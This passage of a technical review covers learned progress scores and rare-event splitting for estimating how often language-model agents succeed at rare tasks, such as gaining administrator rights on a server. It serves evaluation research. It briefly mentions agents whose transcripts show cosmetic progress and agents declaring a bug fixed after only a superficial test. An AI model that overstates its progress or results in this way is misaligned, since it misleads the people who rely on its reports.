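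Lucente and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data. In a system with two variables, the mean squared error of the chain's q was two to three times smaller than with direct labels when the data contained at least four successes. With two or three successes, the direct labels did about as well and were more stable. In a system with six variables, the chain's error was about ten times smaller with roughly five or more successes.

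### What the learned function gains

The two-variable system was the two-channel landscape from Bréhier and colleagues' experiments, but with much stronger noise, so a particle crossed between the deep valleys about once every hundred time units. Lucente and colleagues trained the importance function on one trajectory of 140,000 states with 21 crossings, then used it in adaptive splitting. The variance of the estimate was 1.25 times the theoretical minimum with the learned function, 1.56 times with distance from the first valley, and 1.96 times with horizontal position. Horizontal position therefore needs about 56% more runs than the learned function for the same accuracy.

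With the learned function and at least 250 runs per experiment, the average estimate also agreed with plain simulation. The average was slightly too low when the importance function was horizontal position and slightly too high when it was distance, even over thousands of repeats. Apparent bias could explain the low average but is unlikely to explain the high one, so the two hand-made functions may not be the only source of these errors.

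To see how much data the method needs, Lucente and colleagues trained functions on trajectories with 1 to 21 crossings, usually seven trajectories for each number of crossings. The variance was about 2.6 times the minimum with two crossings and about 1.2 times with eight or more. A function trained on six or fewer crossings could be better or worse than the hand-made ones.

The six-variable system was a toy model of airflow over the North Atlantic, where the flow switches between a strong eastward jet and a meandering, blocked state. A trajectory of 34,000 states with 38 switches gave a variance about 1.4 times the minimum. With very few switches, the variance was more than twice the minimum and sometimes larger than with a hand-made score based on one variable. The hand-made score also gave about the right probability, but the wrong average duration of a switch.

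Eight successes are easy to collect in these systems but hard to collect in an agent evaluation. If γ is 1/10,000, they take about 80,000 complete runs, which on their own would already estimate γ with a relative error of 35%. The evaluator would have to get the training data with less computation. The analogue chain allows this because it can use short pieces of runs that start anywhere. Runs that start from a human-written halfway solution are also valid training data, because they only affect how well the function ranks states.

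The method also needs a measure of similarity between states. Lucente and colleagues represented each state as a list of two or six numbers and used the ordinary distance between lists. They expect the choice of distance to become critical in larger systems. There is no obvious way to measure distance between states that consist of an agent's files and context.

### Neural networks and very small probabilities

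A neural network can learn q without an explicit list of neighbours. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early study by Ma and Dinner in which a network learned to predict measured values of q from distances and angles in a molecule. Measuring each value takes many runs, so most newer methods instead use the analogue chain's condition that q now equals the average of q a short time later.

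Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, review these methods. Let f be the network's estimate of q and let d be f(x) minus the value of f a short time later, counting 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training should bring the average of d from every state x to zero. Squaring d from a single continuation doesn't measure this, because

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

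and the variance would be positive even if f were exactly right. One published remedy is to continue twice from the same state and multiply the two differences. The continuations are independent, so the average of d₁d₂ is (average of d)². An agent evaluator could do this by restarting each saved state twice. Pigeon and colleagues propose a formula that needs only one continuation because it subtracts the effect of the random noise at each step, but it requires the system's equations and a record of the noise.

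When noise is weak, q becomes almost a step function. Without noise, every state leads either to success or to failure, and a little noise changes the outcome only near the boundary. Suppose that a system at distance x from the boundary drifts away from it at speed x, and that noise adds a variance of 2ε per unit of time. Then q satisfies

εq″(x) + xq′(x) = 0

and the solution is the normal distribution function with standard deviation √ε. For ε = 0.01, q rises from 2% at x = −0.2 to 98% at x = 0.2. Dividing the noise by 100 makes this interval ten times narrower.

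On the failure side of the step, q is close to zero but still varies widely. It is 0.0013 at x = −0.3 and 0.0000003 at x = −0.5. Splitting has to distinguish such states because almost all runs start among them. A network that predicts zero for both has a tiny squared error but is useless as an importance function.

The choice of error measure therefore matters. Lucente and colleagues assess a learned q with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). If q is 1/1,000 and a function predicts 1/100,000, its expected Brier score is only 0.1% higher than if it had predicted q exactly. Its expected logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is 46% higher.

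Researchers have used logarithms in training too. According to *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), Peters and Trout fitted q by maximum likelihood in 2006, which is equivalent to minimising the logarithmic loss, and Mitchell and Rotskoff matched the logarithm of q in 2024. Pigeon and colleagues fit the logarithms of q and 1 − q together, so that the network learns values of q near both 0 and 1. In a two-dimensional test, this gave lower errors than fitting q itself on all four of their measures.

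### Simulate, fit, simulate again

Even with a good error measure, a network can't learn about parts of the route that no run has visited. The usual remedy is to alternate between simulating runs and refitting the network. A poor importance function gets some runs a little further than before, refitting to those runs gives a better one, and the next simulation gets further still.

Pigeon and colleagues tested this on a landscape with a Z-shaped route between two valleys. They first fitted a function to 20 short trajectories near the two ends. Then, in each round, they ran adaptive splitting in both directions, cut all the runs, successful or not, into pieces of 400 time steps, and refitted the function. The function had stopped changing after four rounds, when the final training set held 60,000 pieces. They then ran ten new experiments in each direction, each with 100 runs, and compared three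 importance functions. The table gives the estimated probabilities in units of 10⁻⁷, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Importance function | Start to goal | Goal to start |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along a straight line | 0.34 ± 0.66 | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
| Learned network | 4.4 ± 1.1 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Nearly exact q | 5.6 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 1.0 |

The landscape is symmetric, so the two columns should agree. Using straight-line progress as the importance function gave estimates about 16 and 57 times too low, because progress by that measure falls along the middle stroke of the Z. The learned network's intervals are 24% and 23% of its estimates, close to the theoretical 24% for an ideal importance function with the same number of runs. This comparison does not count the simulations used to train the network.

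Menesch, Taimre and Vaisman (2023), in *Automated adaptive multilevel splitting*, start with an easier problem instead. They raise the noise until success is common, fit a function to the runs, lower the noise, and repeat until they reach the real problem. They compared this method with a hand-made score based on distance to the goal, using three systems with 2, 5 and 10 dimensions and probabilities of about 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Their method was generally better for the smaller probabilities, but the fitted functions hurt its performance in higher dimensions, and it had trouble on a landscape with many small bumps. Fitting the function by simply dividing the states into cells nearly always worked better than logistic regression, though it had numerical problems more often.

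An evaluator could make an agent's task easier with hints, then withdraw them one at a time. This would help only if hinted runs succeed in much the same way as unaided ones.

*Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths* (2025) uses a generative model to generate new training states in the region where they are scarce. This is reasonable for molecules, because a list of coordinates is enough to describe a state. But an agent's state includes files and a conversation that have to be consistent with each other, so a generated state may be one that no run could reach.

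### How the loop can miss a route

Repeated fitting can produce an importance function that favors only the first route found. Suppose the success probability γ is 1/10,000, half the successes use route A and half use route B, and the first training set contains successes only from A. The fitted function then gives high scores along A and low scores along B. The next simulation copies the runs on A and discards those on B, unless a run on B reaches the goal without being copied. With 1,000 first-stage runs, a run on B does so in only about 5% of rounds, so nearly every new training set again contains successes only from A.

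The learned importance function depends heavily on which routes to success appear in the first training set. If the two routes are equally common, two successes will both use the same route half the time, and eight successes will all use the same route less than 1% of the time. If route B supplies a tenth of the successes, none of eight successes will use it 43% of the time, and none of 21 will use it 11% of the time. Lucente and colleagues noted that a single crossing of their two-channel landscape couldn't reveal the shape of q, but a training set with one crossing through each channel gave a roughly correct picture of it.

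A loop that has converged may still have missed a route. Pigeon and colleagues stop when two successive functions agree on states taken from successful runs, and in their test the agreement was almost perfect. But this check covers only the routes the simulation has already found. A better test is to repeat the whole loop from independent starting data and see whether the functions agree on one another's successful runs. Runs in which the agent had different instructions can reveal missing routes, and they can also serve as training data.

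### Keeping the estimate unbiased

A learned importance function introduces a new risk of bias. The splitting estimate is unbiased only if each state's score is fixed before the outcomes of runs starting from that state are known.

Suppose that 1,000 runs of the server task produce 50 equally good logins, each with a 5% chance of leading to administrator rights. The evaluator starts 20 runs from each login and fits a function to the results. About 18 of the logins will have no successes, purely by chance, and a flexible function will give them low scores. If the evaluator drops those 18 and starts new runs from the other 32, the new runs will succeed 5% of the time, as they would have from any login. The estimated chance of gaining administrator rights is then 0.032 × 0.05 = 0.0016, but the true value is 0.0025.

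The simplest protection is to fit the function on one set of runs and estimate γ with another. If the function still scores some good logins low, their runs continue, and any successes count toward the estimate.

The evaluator can also refit the function between stages of a fixed-effort experiment. The function for stage 3 may depend on everything that happened in stages 1 and 2, provided the evaluator fixes it before stage 3 begins and keeps all the entrance states of level 2 in the draw. The proof of unbiasedness then still holds wherever the next level is placed, as long as every success counts as reaching it. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a similar freedom in particle simulations, where the number of copies may depend on a run's whole history if each copy's weight is divided by the expected number of copies.

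Adaptive splitting is less flexible. The theorem that Bréhier and Lelièvre quote assumes that the user supplies the score function at the start, so it doesn't apply to an estimate if the function changes partway through.

Several published schemes follow the rule by using separate runs. Garvels and colleagues finish the backward simulation first, and Lucente and colleagues train on a separate trajectory. Menesch and colleagues and Pigeon and colleagues both make their final estimates with a function fitted to earlier runs. *Estimation of AMOC transition probabilities using a machine learning based rare-event algorithm* (2024) estimates the chance that a major Atlantic current collapses within a given time, and it learns q from the data that the splitting algorithm generates. An estimate that uses a q learned this way has the same protection only if it comes from runs made after the fit.

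In a loop of this kind, each round's estimate is unbiased if its importance function came entirely from earlier rounds. An average of the estimates from all the rounds is also unbiased if the evaluator chooses the weights and the number of rounds in advance, so the training runs also help to estimate γ. Reporting only the best-looking round would reintroduce bias.

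## Learned progress scores for language-model agents

A language model can take an agent's whole transcript as input and return a number, so a learned score doesn't need a measure of distance between states. AI researchers already build such scores, mostly to train agents, choose among several answers or stop hopeless runs early. An evaluator could use one as the importance function if the score ranks states by q(x), the tested agent's chance of success from state x.

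### What the scores learn to predict

A value model estimates the chance of final success from a partial run. In the simplest version, it learns from runs with known outcomes, with each state labeled 1 if its run succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the runs come from the tested agent, with the same instructions and tools, the target is q(x). *AgentPRM* (2025) uses a target of this kind, the acting agent's expected future success after each action.

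The agent can also supply the score itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains an agent to state, with every action, the probability that the run will succeed, and rewards it when that probability is close to the actual outcome. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and fits a logistic regression to its activations (the network's internal values) at the end of each action. Both methods still aim to estimate the tested agent's q.

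*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead trained classifiers on other agents' runs on the same benchmark. These classifiers estimate the success rate of a typical agent in that collection, which may rank states differently.

A process reward model grades the individual steps of a solution. It learns from grades that come from people, language models or repeated continuations (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, *Know What You Don't Know*, 2025). In the last method, a language model finishes the solution many times from each step, and the step's label reflects how often the answer is right. The reward model therefore learns to estimate q for the language model that wrote the continuations. Human grades usually record whether a step is correct, which is different from progress because a proof can be free of mistakes whether it has one line or lacks only its last.

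*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a variant, InversePRM, that learns from demonstrations without outcome labels. Such data do not show how often the tested agent would succeed from the demonstrated states or from the messier states it reaches on its own.

A language-model judge is usually prompted, not trained, to score progress. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, the judge is run several times on each subgoal, and a majority vote decides whether the agent has achieved it. The score reflects the judge's assessment of the work done so far, so an agent that has achieved nine of ten subgoals gets 90% even if it has almost no chance of achieving the tenth.

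### What splitting needs from a score

With adaptive levels, only the order of the scores matters. Park and colleagues make the same point about choosing the best of several answers. Miscalibration therefore does harm only when it differs between states. If a model overestimates q tenfold for runs with a long written plan and twofold for the rest, it will rank some runs with long plans above better runs without them.

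A well-calibrated score doesn't necessarily rank states well either. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, studied models that answer the same question with different pieces of evidence. They point out that a score can be perfectly calibrated by assigning every state the average success rate for its problem. Such a score would be useless as an importance function for a single task, because all the states would tie.

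Their experiments also show that calibration can improve while the order of the scores stays the same. The usual measure of order is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On questions that require combining several facts, a simple rescaling of one model's confidence cut its Brier score from 0.182 to 0.123, but the AUROC stayed at 0.738.

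A progress score has to rank states correctly for the agent being tested. Li, Shung and Stadie define a state as sufficient if the model giving the answer usually succeeds from it, so evidence that is sufficient for one model can be insufficient for another. In the server task, a login that exposes a long configuration file may be valuable to an agent that reads such files carefully but worthless to one that skips them.

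A score must also distinguish among states from which success is rare, and repeated continuations help little with this. All 32 continuations fail 97% of the time from a state with q = 1/1,000, and almost always from a state with q = 1/100,000. Both states therefore usually get the label 0, which gives the model no basis for ranking one above the other.

Random errors in the score can also let a run reach a level by luck. A run reaches a level as soon as any one reading is high enough, so each extra reading gives it another chance. Suppose that the true q stays constant for 30 steps and that each reading of ln q has an independent error with standard deviation 1. The highest reading will then be too high by about 2 on average, which is a factor of nearly eight in q. Long runs benefit most because they have the most readings. The evaluator can reduce this effect by scoring only at a few checkpoints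 and averaging several readings at each. Scoring at fewer steps also saves money, since running a language-model judge at every step can be expensive.

Finally, only the task's real success check may assign the highest score. Shi and colleagues stop a run when a classifier is confident enough and record the predicted outcome. This is reasonable for estimating a benchmark score, but if γ is 1/10,000, even a few false predictions of success per thousand runs would far outnumber the true successes. In splitting, a run therefore has to finish even if its predicted success probability is 0.99.

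### How much ranking errors cost

The variance of adaptive splitting is 1 + 2CV² times the ideal when CV² is the same at every level. If ln q is normally distributed with standard deviation σ among states with the same score, CV² is e^(σ²) − 1.

With σ = 1, about two-thirds of the states have a q within a factor of 2.7 of the median. CV² is 1.7 and the variance is about 4.4 times the ideal. For γ = 1/10,000, plain repetition would still need about 24 times as much computation as splitting, even if every replacement took as much as a complete run.

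With σ = 2, the typical factor is 7.4, CV² is 54 and the variance is about 108 times the ideal. But q can't exceed 1, so CV² can't exceed 1/q̄ − 1, where q̄ is the mean of q at the level. This limit falls below 54 once q̄ is above 1.8%. For γ = 1/10,000, it caps the total variance at about 72 times the ideal. At that variance, splitting would be only about 1.5 times as efficient as complete runs.

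Cosmetic progress can easily produce errors of this size. Suppose a judge's score depends equally on ln q and on how well the agent presents its work, and the two vary independently, each with variance 2. Among runs with the same score, ln q still has variance 1, which gives the factor of 4.4. On average, presentation accounts for half of what puts a run above a level. The copies inherit the polished transcript, so later levels also start with many runs that score well mainly because of their presentation.

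Most studies report the AUROC instead of CV², but a simple model connects the two. Suppose success is rare, and that ln q and the score have a joint normal distribution over the states to be ranked. Let τ be the standard deviation of ln q and ρ its correlation with the score. Successes come from states in proportion to q, which raises their average score by ρτ standard deviations. The difference between the scores of a random success and a random failure therefore has mean ρτ and variance 2, in units of the score's standard deviation, so

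AUROC = Φ(z), where z = ρτ/√2

and Φ is the normal distribution function. Among states with the same score, the variance of ln q is τ²(1 − ρ²) = τ² − 2z². Ranking by the score therefore divides 1 + CV² by e^(2z²), whatever the value of τ.

The table gives this factor for several values of the AUROC. The last column assumes τ = 2 and ignores the limit q ≤ 1.

| AUROC within one task | 1 + CV² is divided by | Variance relative to the ideal |
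|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 108 |
| 0.60 | 1.1 | 95 |
| 0.70 | 1.7 | 62 |
| 0.80 | 4.1 | 25 |
| 0.85 | 8.6 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 3.1 |
| 0.92 (perfect order) | 55 | 1 |

An AUROC of 0.60 is almost useless for splitting, though it may be statistically significant. Most of the gain comes at AUROCs above 0.8. Even a perfect ordering has an AUROC of only 0.92 here, because the outcome still depends on chance after the score is read.

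A low AUROC doesn't always mean that a score is bad. If every state has the same q, all scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and any of them will do. To find out whether the score is poor or the states all have the same q, the evaluator has to restart saved states several times, as described earlier.

### Ranking attempts at the same task

An evaluator who wants to estimate γ for one task needs a score that separates good attempts at that task from bad ones. Most studies pool many tasks, so a score can do well in them just by being higher on easy tasks.

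Hathidara measures how well an agent's confidence ranks different tasks and, separately, how well it ranks attempts at the same task. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, playing ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with several attempts at each task. Before training, the confidence it stated in the first three steps had an AUROC of 0.83 across tasks but only 0.61 across attempts at the same task. Four versions of the training raised the AUROC across tasks to between 0.85 and 0.90. They also cut the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But splitting depends on ranking attempts at the same task, and there the AUROC ended between 0.59 and 0.66, with no detectable improvement.

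These comparisons use only 15 to 20 tasks in which some attempts succeeded and others failed. In a second game, TextWorld, training did help the agent rank attempts, raising the AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole run. So attempts at the same task can differ in ways that an agent can learn to recognise, at least early in the run in some environments.

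Hathidara also tested predictors that ignore what the agent is doing. In recorded runs from three environments, step number and output length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, and in two of the environments they matched or beat the trained confidence. Failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step is a sign of failure. A score that falls with every step can therefore predict outcomes well, but it is useless as an importance function because no run scores higher than it did at the start.

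Larger agents' confidence is also a poor predictor of success in the middle of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on hard research questions. They asked each agent for its confidence at every step and also computed several measures from the probabilities of its words. At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. No measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and none reached 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

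Li, Yu and colleagues explain this by changes of direction. An agent's confidence in its current search poorly predicts the outcome if the agent will soon abandon that search. In BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last change and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

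This finding has two possible explanations. The states halfway through may be about equally promising because the useful idea comes later and by chance, in which case splitting wouldn't need an early score or gain much from one. Or some agents may already have found a document that will matter later, but their confidence doesn't reflect it. A better score would then be worth having. The AUROC can't distinguish these cases. It was also computed over pooled tasks, so it may be even lower for attempts at a single question.

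Scores built from word probabilities also depend heavily on how the evaluator combines the step values. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.725 for one such score on a set of telecom customer-service tasks. Combining the same step values differently gave 0.228, far worse than guessing. An evaluator who used that version would systematically copy the less promising runs. A pilot comparing scores with outcomes would reveal the mistake if it included enough successes.

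A more basic limitation of word and action probabilities is that they may contain no information about q. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) gives an example from robot control, where even the best possible policy may choose at random between two actions if the choice has no effect on success. Similarly, a coding agent may be unsure what to call a variable but certain to finish the program.

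Internal activations seem to predict success earlier than visible behaviour does. Ruan and colleagues recorded 800 runs of each of three small models in each of two environments, the crafting game TextCraft and the simulated shop WebShop. In the first round of interaction, a score based on visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length, was barely better than chance. Probes on the models' activations were already as accurate in that round as the behavioural score was at its best, and adding behavioural data did not improve them. In the best case, stopping runs with poor scores reduced the amount of generated text by 60% while keeping about 90% of the successes.

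Using those stops to save money when estimating γ would make the estimate about 10% too low. The same probe would cause no bias if used as an importance function. But it requires access to the network's internals, and the results are again pooled across tasks. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks absent from its training data, so its performance can't come from memorising particular tasks, but it could come from recognising hard ones.

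The most encouraging results come from measuring the success rate in each state directly. Li, Shung and Stadie had a fixed model answer many times from each set of evidence, then trained a copy to predict the success rate before answering. On questions that combine several facts, the AUROC of one 27-billion-parameter model rose from 0.74 to 0.83. Their measure of how well confidence follows changes in success between states of the same problem rose from 0.27 to 0.72. However, one continuation of an agent run can take hours, much longer than answering a question, and the success rates in their study were far above 1/10,000.

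### Learning from other agents

When the tested agent almost never succeeds, its runs contain too few successes to train a value model. A more capable agent can supply enough, so it matters whether a score learned from one agent works for another.

Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 runs by 16, 37 and 22 agents on three benchmarks. They trained classifiers to predict the outcomes of runs, using all agents but one, and tested them on the agent left out. The features included counts of edits and tests, error messages, the text of the task and, where available, the official solution. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the classifiers stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy. Agents' measured success rates changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

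So some signs of success and failure carry over between agents. But 1.1 percentage points is 110 times a γ of 1/10,000. The classifiers can also learn which tasks are hard, since other agents attempted the same ones. Predicting outcomes in cases where a classifier is confident is easier than ordering the uncertain cases, and most of the computation in splitting goes to runs that will probably fail.

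In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) used 4,989 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified to look for agents on which a predictor of the same design is unreliable. To compare two unseen agents fairly, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight and applied it to both. After Cao corrected for each agent's overall success rate, the typical difference in calibration between two agents was only 0.02 for predictions of success and 0.04 for predictions of failure.

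Two errors persisted in every check. The predictor's confident predictions of success for GPT-5 mini averaged about 97% probability, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Its predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were also overconfident, by about 11 percentage points. Cao could not confirm either error on a second benchmark.

Such errors are harmless for splitting if they affect all of an agent's states alike, but they are a warning sign if they come from a particular habit, such as declaring a bug fixed after a superficial test, because runs with that habit would rank too high. Cao measured calibration only when the predictor was confident enough to stop a run, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

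Process reward models make larger errors, and the errors depend on the model that continues the solution. Park and colleagues had six language models solve mathematics problems, restarted each from its partial solutions and compared the measured success rates with the reward models' scores. On MATH500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, the average calibration error of a leading reward model was between 0.10 and 0.28. On harder problems from AIME, an American competition, it was between 0.24 and 0.51, almost always because the scores were too high. The reward model has no information about which model will continue, so it gives a partial solution the same score whether a strong or a weak model has to finish it.

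This matters less for splitting than it seems, since each evaluation involves only one agent. A better test is whether choosing by score improves the answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 solutions raised the weakest model's accuracy on MATH500 from 23% to 48%. On the 60 AIME problems, the same model was right 0.4% of the time, and choosing by score produced no correct answers. With so few successes this could be bad luck, but such low success rates are the ones that matter for small γ. Stronger models did gain on AIME, one of them from 14% to 27%.

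Park and colleagues then retrained the last layer of the reward model to predict quantiles of each model's measured success rate, which reduced the calibration error in every case. For the weakest model on AIME, the mean squared error fell to 0.003, but a constant score near zero would have done almost as well because nearly all the success rates were close to zero. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also treats the success probability of a partial solution as uncertain and estimates its quantiles. A conservative quantile is useful for deciding how many more attempts to make, but it helps splitting only if it improves the ranking of partial solutions.

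### Learned values in text generation

Sequential Monte Carlo, a close relative of splitting, already generates text by scoring partial texts. It extends many of them at once, gives each a weight and copies those with high weights. The scoring function is called a twist function. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, define the best twist function as the expected final score of a text, given its beginning. If the final score is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 otherwise, this function is exactly q, and the normalising constant that the method estimates is γ. They credit Zhao and colleagues, who published on twisted sequential Monte Carlo in 2024, with learning approximations to this function for language models.

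Calibration matters more here than in adaptive splitting, because the number of copies depends on the size of the weights. The square root of q ranks all texts correctly, but if it is used as a twist function, a text that is 100 times as promising gets only ten times as many copies. Adaptive levels are therefore a better choice when a learned score ranks texts well but its values are unreliable.

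Loula and colleagues chose programmed scores over learned ones, which they say need extensive training for each problem. For example, they checked partial programs for errors or ran them on test cases. In four applications, including data-science code and database queries, their method let small models outperform models more than eight times as large. It also outperformed methods that check only finished texts, while using a fifth to a tenth as many texts. So checks on partial texts can identify which ones to copy, at least when the aim is to produce good answers rather than to estimate a small probability.

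Their method assumes that a partial text with a score of zero can never recover. That is true of a program with an illegal first line, but agents often break something and then repair it. An importance function for agents should therefore give a low but nonzero score to code that doesn't run.

### Two splitting studies on language models

Two papers from 2026 apply splitting to language models, though neither uses a score that predicts later success. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the event is that a model's most likely next token (word-piece) is a particular rare one. The state is a vector of activations just before the model's output. The score is the target token's output value minus the highest output value of any other token, and the event occurs when the score is above zero.

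The known rates are the most useful part of this study for evaluators. The models have only one, two or four layers, so an earlier project could run them on 2³² random inputs to measure probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Compared with these rates, the splitting estimates were less biased than the best earlier method's, though they varied more from token to token. Some were far too low, which the study attributes to drawing activations from a fitted distribution whose tails don't match those of the real activations. This mismatch resembles starting an agent from prepared states that it wouldn't reach by itself, and a better score wouldn't correct it.

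In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a random prompt makes a model produce an extremely long or repetitive response. They turn a vector of random numbers into a prompt, send it to the model and score the finished response by either its number of tokens or a measure of repeated phrases. The algorithm then moves copies of the highest-scoring vectors by small random steps, as the first study does with activations. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe cases with as few as 200 responses.

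Both studies define the event by the score itself, and the algorithm computes that score immediately and without error from a complete state. An agent's progress score, by contrast, has to be a forecast, because success depends on actions the agent hasn't taken yet. The prompts in Eshra and colleagues' study also come from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often ordinary users would see such responses.

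### A test against a known success rate

No published study appears to have used a learned progress score to split an agent's runs and then compared the estimated success rate with a known one. Such a test needs little compute or storage with a small model and a text game, where a run lasts at most a few dozen steps and the whole environment fits in a small file.

The evaluator would choose one task that the agent completes about once in 200 runs, shortening the step limit if the agent succeeds more often than that. In 20,000 complete runs, the agent would succeed about 100 times, which is enough to estimate the true success rate with a relative error of 10%. The same number of runs would be too few to give a useful reference if γ were 1/10,000.

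Five importance functions would then compete on this task:

- hand-written milestones
- a value model trained on separate runs of the same agent
- the same kind of model trained only on other agents' runs
- a language-model judge
- the length of the transcript, as a deliberately poor choice

The evaluator would fix each function and use a pilot to set its levels for three stages, each with a success rate of about 17%. With 100 runs per stage, the ideal relative error of one experiment is 39%. If CV² were 1.7 at both intermediate levels, the error would be about 60%. Forty independent repeats, or 12,000 partial runs per function, should be enough to show such a difference.

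All five averages should agree with the reference rate, including the one for transcript length. If they are all too high or all too low, the likely cause is an incomplete snapshot or a programming error. The evaluator should also take about 50 saved states from each level and run each one to the end of the task 20 times, to check whether the estimated CV² explains the observed variance. The comparison has to include the computation used for training and scoring, since a judge that halves the variance but triples the computation isn't worth using.

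A separate check can test for cosmetic progress. The evaluator takes some saved states, adds a confident but empty progress report to each transcript, and scores them again. The evaluator then restarts the agent many times from both the original and edited versions, because the added text could change what the agent does. If the report raises the score but not the success rate, the judge is giving higher scores for presentation.

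The evaluator could reach smaller probabilities by joining two such tasks into one. The agent would have to solve both, and would start the second with an empty context, a new environment and a full step limit. Starting fresh would make the two successes independent, so a pair of tasks with success rates of 1/200 each has a known γ of 1/40,000. With 20,000 complete runs of each task, the relative error in γ is about 14%. Measuring γ directly to the same accuracy would take about two million runs. The joined task tests whether a score can rank early states with a tiny q. It has an obvious milestone in the middle, though, so it doesn't test whether a score can track progress through a long task without one.
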